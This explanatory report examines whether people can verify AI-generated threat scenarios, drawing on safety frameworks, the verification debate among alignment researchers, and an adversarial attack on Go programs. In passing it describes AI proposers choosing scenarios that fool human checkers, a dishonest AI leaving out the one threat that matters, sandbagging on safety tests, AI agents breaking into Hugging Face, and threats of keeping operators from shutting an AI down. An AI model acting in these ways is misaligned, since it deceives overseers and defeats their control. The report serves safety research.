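# Can people check threats they could not have thought of? AI-generated threat scenarios and human verification

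## The argument and what it asks of human checkers

Risk management starts with identifying hazards, because nobody can estimate the chance of a failure, or pay for a safeguard against it, before someone has thought of it. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power learned about many of their hazards from accidents and changed their practices in response. Developers of the most capable AI systems have less room to learn that way, partly because some of the harms could be irreversible or global, and because AI capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). These developers therefore try to list the dangers beforehand.

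Some people hope that AI systems can help with the list of threats. An AI system would describe ways harm could come about, including ways no person had considered, and people would only have to judge whether each description holds up. Much depends on whether people can make that judgment about threats they could not have thought of themselves.

### Dangers that nobody has named

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it looks for in its models and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks. The frameworks all set thresholds in advance, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum explains in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds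 for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A model that reaches a threshold gets closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a four-row table covering help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

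Both policies work like a lookup table. Staff test for a named capability, and if the result crosses a threshold, a safeguard follows. A danger missing from the table has no test, so it can't trigger a safeguard. A general safeguard may still happen to protect against it (good security around a model hinders thieves whatever they want the model for), but the table doesn't ensure this.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, one of which is having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on it. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a deliberate search. The scores measure what companies wrote in one kind of document, which may differ from what their staff do, and Anthropic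 has since rewritten the policy that was scored. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers also research unknown or emerging risks. OpenAI keeps a second list, its "Research Categories", for capabilities that don't yet qualify for tracking, such as deliberate underperformance on safety tests, but somebody had to think of those too.

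Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compare the situation to walking through a minefield, where you want to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones you can't yet detect. They read five safety frameworks, including the 2023 version of OpenAI's, and found that most of the effort goes to risks companies can already detect and very little to those they cannot. They are not neutral, since they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence. But Stelling and colleagues, using a scoring sheet, reached much the same finding on this point.

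Monitoring based on a list of expected dangers can also fall short in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI afterward wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, and had now widened it.

### The argument

An AI system that could fill in missing rows would therefore be very valuable. The argument that people could use one is as follows.

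1. An AI system can propose real threats that people would have missed.
2. People can tell the real threats among its proposals from the unreal ones, at a cost they can afford.
3. So people working with the AI system will foresee more threats than people working alone.

In this report, a *threat scenario* is a description of how a particular harm could happen, specific enough that someone could judge at least parts of it right or wrong. The *proposer* is whoever generates the scenario, here usually an AI system. The *checker* is the person who decides, with or without tools, whether the threat is real.

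The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the AI that proposes threats to be reliable. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook argues that unreliable answers from generative AI in general are tolerable when checking an answer is far easier than producing it, because people can throw the bad ones away.

*Generation–verification asymmetry* is the situation in which checking a candidate answer takes much less effort or skill than finding one. Someone solving a sudoku has to try many candidates against the constraints, as Wei describes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but anyone who knows the rules can check a full grid by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, a stranger might need years to guess a good password, while a login screen can check each guess in a second. The alignment researchers Jan Leike, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth disagree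 about how far the asymmetry extends beyond such clear-cut cases. Leike defends it as a very general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

In both examples the answer is a *witness*, something supplied with a claim that lets a checker confirm it directly. The filled grid is a witness to the claim that the puzzle has a solution. Cook's less obvious example is a certificate that a very large number is prime. Producing the certificate takes a great deal of computation, but others can verify it quickly without repeating that work or trusting the person who made it. The closest equivalent among threats is a program that triggers a software flaw, because the checker can run it and see what happens.

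Many threat scenarios are prose with no witness to check, and the comparison with sudoku is weaker for them. Wei points out that some ideas take far longer to check than to propose. His example is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes one sentence to propose but would take years to test for benefits to a population. Checking a story about how some institution might slowly fail looks more like testing the diet than checking a sudoku solution.

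Preparation can make checking easier. Wei notes that checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and that with good test cases nobody has to read a program line by line to see whether it works. People can't prepare an answer key for unforeseen threats, because it would have to list those threats. Test cases are more promising. A replica of a computer network can show whether an attack works even if the people who built the replica never imagined that attack.

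The two premises are also in tension. People sometimes miss a threat because there are too many possibilities to go through in the time they have. Premise 2 is fairly safe in that case, as with the sudoku, because the checker knows the rules and will recognise the answer on sight. But people also miss threats because they lack knowledge. The danger may depend on a fact of chemistry that the checker never learned, or on a regularity that no human has noticed. Whatever kept her from finding the threat may then keep her from recognising it when an AI system shows it to her. A specialist might be able to help if the missing knowledge exists somewhere. Otherwise the checker needs a witness or an experiment, because she doesn't know enough to judge the threat herself.

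### Five questions inside one

Asking "Is this threat real?" involves at least five questions. In a made-up scenario, an AI system reads a hospital's plans and reports that the backup generator and the water pumps depend on the same controller, so a fault in that controller during a power cut would stop both.

1. *Is the account coherent?* An engineer reads it against the plans and looks for contradictions.
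2. *Could it happen?* She reproduces the fault on a test rig and watches whether both systems stop.
3. *How likely is it?* She now needs failure rates for the controller and for the mains, and some idea of whether the two tend to fail together. A lightning strike might take out both.
4. *How bad would it be?* The answer depends on how long the fault lasts, how many patients need powered equipment, and whether staff can bring in water by hand.
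5. *What has been left out?* The account may omit a manual override that makes the whole scenario harmless. The hospital may also have other shared components that the AI system never mentioned.

A checker may manage the first two and fail the rest, and more skill won't always fix that. One successful test shows that the pumps can stop, but likelihood is usually estimated from a record of similar events, and a threat that nobody had thought of tends not to have one. The engineer can still build an estimate from the parts, because controllers and power grids do have records. Someone checking a scenario about an unprecedented political crisis may have no parts with records to build from.

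OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm has an identifiable causal pathway, OpenAI can measure the capability, the harm would be severe and new relative to existing tools, and its effects would be immediate or beyond remedy. Of its criteria, the causal pathway roughly covers questions 1 and 2, and severity covers question 4. Likelihood is not a separate criterion. Because the capability must be measurable, OpenAI would not track a real threat that an AI system proposed and a person found convincing until somebody had devised a test for it. OpenAI might place such a threat among its Research Categories, which exist partly for dangers that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously.

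Regulators do ask about likelihood. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that follow it identify risks and then assess how likely and how severe each one is, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Companies find this difficult even for dangers they chose themselves. None of the twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues published probability or severity scores for its risk models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet such laws, covers four categories of risk. OpenAI reports that it estimates severity and probability for three of them, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for the fourth, harmful manipulation. Most people would agree that AI-driven manipulation could happen, but that doesn't establish how likely it is.

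Showing that nothing has been left out is harder still, because it requires a different type of claim. A single example can prove an *existence claim*, that at least one threat of a given kind exists, but not a *completeness claim*, that no threat of that kind has been missed. Cook describes the same difference in mathematics, where you can show that a problem has a solution by producing one, but to show that it has none, you have to consider whether you have looked hard enough. Mathematicians can sometimes produce a certificate that no solution exists, because they have stated exactly what would count as a solution. Nobody has done that for "ways in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe".

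Anthropic's March 2025 policy promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat model "represents a substantial amount of risk", which committed the company to claiming that its list of substantial threats was complete. Collman and colleagues objected with one example, extremely persuasive AI, which the policy had left out as not yet well enough understood. Whether that example carries substantial risk is debatable, but the form of the objection is right, because a single substantial threat outside the list would disprove the claim.

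An AI proposer can also show that the experts' list is incomplete by finding a single confirmed threat they overlooked, and this is worth knowing even apart from the threat itself. But it can't show that a list is complete. If it proposes 500 scenarios and then begins to repeat itself, there may be nothing left to find, or the AI system may have a blind spot, quite possibly one it shares with the people whose writing it learned from.

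### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose the checkers agree on one test for whether a threat is real, such as "could it happen?". Let *p* be the share of proposed threats that are real. A checker who never makes a mistake has to examine 1/*p* proposals, on average, to find each real threat. That is 20 proposals if *p* is 5% and 100 if *p* is 1%. For this checker, the *confirmation rate*, the share of proposed threats that prove real when checked, equals *p*.

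Even with perfect checkers, then, the asymmetry between finding and checking has to be large enough to save work. Suppose checking one scenario takes a tenth of the work an expert needs to find a real threat unaided. At *p* = 5%, the checker does 20 checks per real threat, which is twice the expert's work. Checking saves work only if one check takes less than a fraction *p* of the work of finding a threat. This comparison doesn't apply to threats that no expert would ever have found, which matter most to the argument. For those, the question is whether one more real threat is worth 20 checks.

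Real checkers make mistakes of two kinds. Let *s* be the share of real threats that the checker accepts, and let *f* be the *false acceptance rate*, the share of unreal threats that the checker wrongly accepts as real. Of all proposals, a share *ps* is real and accepted, and a share (1−*p*)*f* is unreal and accepted. So the real share of the accepted threats is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1−*p*)*f*).

Among 1,000 proposals with *p* = 5%, 50 are real and 950 are unreal. A checker with *s* = 90% accepts 45 of the real ones. If *f* is 20%, she also accepts 190 unreal ones, so only 45 of her 235 accepted threats, or about 19%, are real. If *f* is 1%, she accepts between nine and ten unreal ones, and the real share rises to about 83%. The table gives the real share of accepted threats for a few other values, with *s* kept at 90%.

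| Share of proposals that are real (*p*) | *f* = 20% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 19% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 82% | 96% |

When real threats are rare, the share of accepted threats that are real depends mostly on *f*. With *p* at 5% and *f* at 20%, a checker who stopped missing real threats would raise that share from 19% to only 21%, while halving her false acceptances would raise it to 32%. Equivalently, the odds that an accepted threat is real are the odds before checking multiplied by *s*/*f*. At *p* = 5% the starting odds are 1 to 19, so the checker must accept real threats 19 times as readily as unreal ones to reach even odds.

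Suppose the checker can answer only the first of the five questions and accepts whatever is coherent. Language models write coherent prose about unreal threats as easily as about real ones, so *f* will be close to *s*, the ratio will be near 1, and the accepted pile will contain about the same share of real threats as the original pile. The checker will have read 1,000 scenarios and learned almost nothing about which threats are real. A witness, such as a program that is supposed to crash a server, pushes *f* towards zero because the checker can run it and see whether the server crashes.

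False acceptances also inflate the reported confirmation rate. The checker in the first example accepts 235 of 1,000 proposals, so a report based on her judgments would give a confirmation rate of 23.5%, almost five times the true share. A second checker helps if her mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both have *s* = 90% and *f* = 20%, and they accept only the proposals they agree are real, the share of accepted proposals that are real rises to about 52%, but they also miss 19% of the real threats instead of 10%. The gain shrinks or disappears if both are fooled by the same persuasive sentence.

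Still, 19% may be good enough for some purposes. It is nearly four times the share in the original pile. If the precaution is cheap and the harm enormous, a company might reasonably guard against all 235 threats, though it probably won't if the precaution is to halt development.

Both *p* and *f* can change, so measuring them once is not enough. Asking an AI system for stranger scenarios will presumably lower *p*, and a proposer that learns what its checkers find convincing will raise *f*. Estimating *f* requires a set of proposals already known to be true or false by some other means. Software maintainers can get one by running the programs. Researchers studying a threat that nobody can stage could plant scenarios they know to be impossible and count how many the checkers accept. However, this would measure *f* only for the planted scenarios, and the AI system's own mistakes might be harder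 to spot.

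## Is checking easier than finding in general?

A checker with a witness wrongly accepts few unreal threats, while one who can judge only whether a story is coherent may accept most of them. Researchers in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, have argued for years about which situation is more typical. They wanted to know whether people could hand alignment research to AI systems and check the results. Threat scenarios raise the same difficulty, since a person has to judge work that she didn't do and perhaps couldn't have done.

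### Evaluation in everyday life

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, argues mainly from examples that checking is easier than finding. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. Leike argues that if those judgments carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't assess their staff would outcompete the rest.

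His most detailed example is academic research, which he concedes is notoriously hard to evaluate. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers who spend three hours each take 12 hours in total. Yet in an experiment at the conference, committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

That figure should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would both accept about 6% and both reject about 56%, so they would agree on 62.5%. Real reviewers do better than that, but not by a huge margin. Agreement also isn't accuracy, because both committees can be misled by the same plausible mistake. Leike draws a modest conclusion, that the principle seems true at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

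Leike has another argument that doesn't depend on statistics. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again alone. Likewise, if only people who could have discovered a threat were able to recognise it, there would be little point in engineers warning each other, yet they plainly do learn from each other's warnings. One critic replied that the opposite problem is more likely, because people too easily believe informal arguments with hidden flaws. Both can be right, since Leike's argument shows that checkers accept a fair share of correct claims, while the critic worries that they also accept a lot of false ones.

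Leike lists exceptions too. Dietary supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to find out. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than honest work. A reviewer who isn't allowed to run a program might find rewriting it from scratch easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. People who check threat scenarios are often in a similar position, since they can't start an epidemic or a war to test a scenario.

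In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is more optimistic about alignment than ever, partly because people can still read and understand what AI models produce. But he says that what to do once they can't is an unsolved problem. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer to test against, although his team focused on them for much of 2025. He counts alignment research among them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) likewise calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and relies on benchmarks and automated audits that measure common failures such as deception. Evaluating such work is hard, though it may still be easier than producing it.

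### The program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the intuition behind Leike's principle comes from an unrepresentative set of problems. In computer science, the class *P* contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP (for grids of any size) because a correctly filled grid proves the "yes". Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

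Leike cites the belief that P ≠ NP in support of his principle that checking is easier than finding. Wentworth points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So the belief means only that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, and it doesn't establish how many real problems have solutions that are easy to check.

He then gives an example in which verification is harder than generation. Generating a program that eventually halts is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, so verification is impossible in general.

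The example shows that being able to produce something with a property doesn't make you able to tell whether other people's work has it. A programmer can stick to the kinds of program she understands, but a reviewer has to judge whatever code is submitted.

The example doesn't show that checking is hard in any particular case. It's easy to see that a program without loops or recursion halts. Running any program that halts will eventually prove that it does, though this may take longer than anyone can wait. No amount of waiting proves that a program will run forever. The example also leaves out the witness, because it compares producing a program with judging the program alone, when the checker could have demanded a proof with it. Multiplying two large primes shows the difference a witness makes. A checker given only the product would generally have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly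 two prime factors, which can be extremely slow. If she is also given the two primes, she can confirm it in moments.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, says that when he can't tell whether a solution meets his request, he would ask for a different one. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler. If he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets does, he can ask for another.

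This works well for sand and programs because many different piles and programs would satisfy the person who ordered them. But a threat is real or unreal whatever the checker wants, and rejecting an obscure one doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 50 of them real, the checker accepts 90% of real threats and 20% of unreal ones. Suppose she starts rejecting everything unclear, and now accepts only 1% of unreal threats but also only 30% of real ones. About 61% of the threats she accepts are now real, up from 19%. However, she has rejected 35 real threats instead of five, and these are probably the least familiar ones, which were the reason for asking an AI system. She can ask the AI system to explain an obscure threat more clearly or supply a test for it, and sometimes that will make the threat clear enough to check.

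### Flaws that buyers miss

Wentworth's other main argument is that buyers often can't tell when ordinary goods are bad. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched his keyboard, desk, chair or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find problems that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For instance, his desk and screen may hold his neck at an awkward angle, and he adjusts without thinking and gets a sore neck hours later. Buyers who don't know what to look for can't reward a better product, so manufacturers have little reason to make one.

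Several people objected that Wentworth's examples don't contradict Leike. The examples show that checking isn't easy, they said, while Leike and Christiano claim only that it is easier than making the thing yourself. For example, a person who can't make a water bottle can still tell whether one leaks.

That is a fair defence of Leike and Christiano, but the argument for AI-assisted foresight needs checks to be feasible and accurate as well as easier than discovery. So Wentworth's household goods count against its second premise, to the extent that his account is right. His evidence is mostly his own expectation, and he says that testing it properly would take deep research into many different products. One commenter who looked into popular products reported the opposite, mostly finding good design decisions that he hadn't appreciated.

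Wentworth's strongest reply came in the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argues that people can't safely hand over the work of aligning an AI system if their survival depends on even one property of the system that they can't verify. This argument doesn't require most important properties to be hard to verify.

The reply is weaker against a list of threats than against a design. An engineer who accepts a reactor design with one hidden flaw may lose the reactor. If she accepts a list of 50 threats and one is imaginary, she takes one unnecessary precaution, which can be expensive, but she still has 49 real threats she might not have known about. The reply applies fully when someone uses the list to argue that a system is safe, because then a single missing threat can be fatal.

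### Threats that nobody could confirm

Christiano's best argument concerns security flaws. He agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether software is secure, since a defender has to inspect all of it to find a flaw that an attacker has hidden in one place. But he says that a correct claim that the software has a particular flaw is usually quite easy to verify. Leike (2023) makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If an AI assistant names the input that triggers a bug and the line of code responsible, a programmer can confirm the bug far more easily than she could have found it. AI-assisted foresight needs this form of checking. Christiano asked Wentworth for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

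Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect to have an example, because if such cases existed, people would mostly fail to notice them and would struggle to verify any he put forward. If people dismiss threats as unproven whenever nobody can confirm them, they will report having seen none, whether such threats are common or rare. Not having seen any therefore does little to show how common they are.

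Christiano gave several answers. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, instead of ones that are impossible to confirm. If difficulty varies gradually, a field with many unconfirmable flaws should also have many that take a hundred hours, and people would notice those. He had also looked at a contest in which programmers write harmful code that appears innocent, and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. In software, a person who can't persuade anyone that a flaw is real can demonstrate it by attacking the system.

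Christiano's argument is more convincing for software, because running the attack shows whether a reported flaw is real. Maintainers who receive AI-written reports of flaws can even time how long each one takes to confirm. Wentworth's argument is more convincing where nobody can run the attack. He gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers on it do their jobs correctly. If the product fails, a worker can't tell whether his own part was to blame without a large and expensive investigation. A proposed cause of a bank's collapse or a political crisis can remain in doubt for the same reason, even after the event.

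A case from mathematics supports both men's views. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error. Once he pointed it out, others could confirm it, as Christiano would expect. But in 1885, someone might have cited Kempe's proof as evidence that experts could check such proofs.

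### Persuasive and superhuman proposers

So far we have assumed that the proposer is indifferent to whether the checker makes mistakes. Wentworth drops this assumption in his first objection to Leike, in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He argues that if people select research proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select proposals that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

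Suppose one unreal threat scenario in 100 would fool a particular checker. If she sees a random sample of unreal scenarios, her false acceptance rate is about 1%. Now suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 unreal scenarios and submits the ten it predicts she is most likely to accept. If its predictions are good, she accepts all ten, and her false acceptance rate is 100% even though she is as careful as before. Training a system on which scenarios people accept would push it toward submitting scenarios that fool them, even without any intention to deceive.

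Christiano rejects the conclusion that evaluation offers no advantage until the evaluator is nearly perfect, and the same example supports him. If only one unreal scenario in 100,000 would fool the checker, a batch of 1,000 would most likely contain no such scenario for the AI system to select. He also thinks the severity of the problem differs by field, with mathematics at the easy end and alignment research somewhere in the middle.

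Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further than Wentworth in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He considers a plan decisive enough to prevent a catastrophe from other AI systems, made by an AI system that is smarter than people in the area where it is working. He argues that this system would consider options people don't, and that its plan would take effect in a world people only partly understand. A plan that people couldn't have made would also depend on facts they don't know, so they couldn't work out all its results. If they could, he says, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that area. He concludes that people couldn't check any output from such a system that was decisive enough to prevent the catastrophe.

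Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this claim is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of practical research and development. He also dislikes the focus on a single decisive act, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions.

When asked for examples, he said that it is easier to verify that general relativity explains existing observations than to invent the theory, and easier to tell that someone has built a good quantum computer than to build one. He calls the quantum computer case completely clear if you can run experiments on the machine, and his software example assumes that the checker can use the program, ask for explanations and see good tests. Evaluation also seems easier to him in philosophy and "useful exercises in futurism",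 but he says that the evidence there is less objective and that other people have different intuitions. A scenario about an unprecedented crisis is more like philosophy or futurism than like a quantum computer that someone can test.

Neither man could test the claim on a superhuman AI system, and Leike wrote in January 2026 that current models weren't really superhuman yet. Yudkowsky's argument is about trusting a plan, which requires people to rule out every harmful effect, whereas checking a threat requires them only to confirm that one harmful effect can happen. An AI system might be able to prove that a threat is real to people who could never tell whether its plans were safe, although Yudkowsky also expects strategies that people wouldn't understand even after seeing them. A dishonest AI system could also mislead people while describing only real threats, for example by reporting 50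 of them and leaving out the one that mattered.

### Three forms of threat

Writing threat claims in logical notation makes the dispute easier to follow. Let W(*a*) mean that attack *a* succeeds, and W(*a*,*d*) that it succeeds when the defender responds with *d*. An "attack" can also be an accident, such as the controller fault in the hospital example. ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for all" and ¬ means "not".

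| Form | Hospital example | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| ∃*a* W(*a*) | Some single fault stops both the generator and the pumps | One such fault, shown on a test rig |
| ∀*a* ¬W(*a*) | No single fault stops both | A check of every fault, or a general proof |
| ∃*a* ∀*d* W(*a*,*d*) | An intruder can keep both stopped whatever the staff do | One attack, plus a check of every response to it |

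The first row is an existence claim. It resembles a question in NP because one example proves it, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the example. The argument for AI-assisted foresight is strongest for such claims, because the AI system can search by any method and the engineer only has to test one fault.

The second row is a completeness claim. It resembles a question in *co-NP*, the counterpart of NP, where every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One working attack refutes the claim that there are none, but most computer scientists believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof. Others do, and engineers can often design a system so that a short proof exists. For example, many websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a few formatting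 options instead, which leaves programmers far fewer possibilities to rule out, but nobody can similarly restrict the ways a society might fail.

Fixing flaws one at a time doesn't establish a completeness claim either. Suppose an AI system reports a flaw, engineers confirm and fix it, and they repeat this until the AI system finds nothing more. After 200 rounds, they have fixed 200 flaws, but they don't know whether any remain or whether their repairs introduced new ones. An empty search is evidence that no flaw remains only to the extent that the search would have found one. If a flaw remained and each independent search had a 10% chance of finding it, 30 searches in a row would miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the AI system can't recognise that type of flaw, no number of empty searches is evidence that it is absent. The repairs still make the software safer, especially if attackers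 search with similar tools.

The third row combines the other two, and many strategic threats belong there. Whether a plan wins a war, swings an election or keeps operators from shutting down an AI system depends on how other people respond. If an AI system supplies the attack *a*, that is almost enough to verify an existence claim. For a threat in the third row, the checker must still establish ∀*d* W(*a*,*d*), meaning that *a* works against every defence *d*, which is a completeness claim about defences.

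A checker with a short list of defences can try them all. If the hospital has 20 measures that staff can switch on or off, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. One test with everything switched on would be enough if the measures never interfered with each other, but they often do. For example, disconnecting the controller from the network may shut out the intruder but also stop staff from restarting the pumps remotely. Staff may also respond in a way that isn't on the list, such as carrying water in by hand. A critic has an easier job, because they need to find only one response that defeats a particular attack.

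The order of the symbols matters too. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, so ∀*d* ∃*a* is true, but no move beats all the others, so ∃*a* ∀*d* is false. The warning that attackers will always get around any fixed defence is a ∀*d* ∃*a* claim, the weaker of the two. It may be true even if defenders could stop each attack once they saw it coming.

Real conflicts involve many moves and countermoves, so the formula grows into "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move...". For games of limited length, such questions are typical of *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains questions outside both NP and co-NP. Checking can still be feasible. At Leike's talk, an audience member described a result from around 1990 about a checker who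 can question a far more powerful prover and choose some of the questions at random. The prover can convince the checker that White can force a win in a game like chess, even if the checker doesn't know the winning moves. But the method translates the game into statements about polynomials, and the audience member had tried and failed to think of a real-world counterpart. A diplomatic crisis has no agreed rules to translate. When the discussion turned to how people evaluate one another's work, Leike said he didn't know whether anyone had a good way to figure out what good economic policy is.

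A checker can often replace the third form with an easier one by asking whether an attack would succeed against *d*₀, the defence in place today, rather than against every defence. The claim becomes ∃*a* W(*a*,*d*₀), which is an existence claim again, and the hospital could test it in an exercise with its actual staff. If the attack succeeds, that is often enough to justify a precaution. But the result holds only until the defence changes, and the hospital will probably change it soon after a successful attack in the exercise.

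## An attack on Go programs found by a machine and repeated by a person

An attack on a fixed defence is easiest to check when people can obtain the defender and run the attack as often as they like, as they can with Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2016. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time.

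### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo uses it to search possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits.

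The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It started with random play and trained against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player learns slowly from a strong opponent because it almost always loses, so the researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more before each move.

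When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games by securing one corner, leaving a few stones in KataGo's territory and passing. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. Some Go players doubted that this was a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that those stones were dead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched version.

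This time the adversary found what the researchers call the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group, waits for KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that KataGo has many chances to save its ring but doesn't take them. The adversary captures the ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture.

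The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice player, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games listed in *Human games*, a page of the project's game records. The adversary predicted his replies as if he were KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage, but the researchers expect it would have lost anyway.

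### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without any help from a computer. On the online Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the server's strongest bot. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points left to win. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with each using 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack on several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

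This attack is a very clear success for AI-assisted foresight. Finding it took about 2,200 GPU-days, or six years of work for a single graphics processor, but a person could check it in a few games. If ordinary play had given Pelrine a 1% chance of winning each game, which is generous against a superhuman program, he would have won three in a row only once in a million attempts. A player who tries an attack that doesn't work will lose, so the false acceptance rate is close to zero.

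The search also filtered out threats that weren't real. The adversary must have tried a vast number of losing strategies, but the results of its games eliminated them before anyone looked. Pelrine therefore never had to read the 1/*p* proposals that a checker would normally examine for each real threat. This filtering requires a way to score every attempt automatically.

People could also confirm the attack and carry it out themselves without understanding why KataGo failed. Its developer, David Wu, suggested that the cause might be its convolutional neural network, which could have learned to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, even though those patterns are unreliable for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the idea by training a strong Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. The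 cyclic attack beat that program too, so Wu's plausible explanation was wrong, or at least incomplete.

However, this was a threat of the easier kind, because people already knew enough to recognise it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Such rings rarely occur in games between humans, and there are far too many ways to play Go for anyone to try them all. But a decent player who sees the position can tell that the ring is in danger, and Tseng and colleagues write that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack.

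### New attacks on defended versions

Pelrine's wins prove that the attack works against particular programs. Tony Wang had already beaten the adversary himself, which showed that a defender can stop the attack. It was less clear whether a Go program could learn to defend itself as well as he did.

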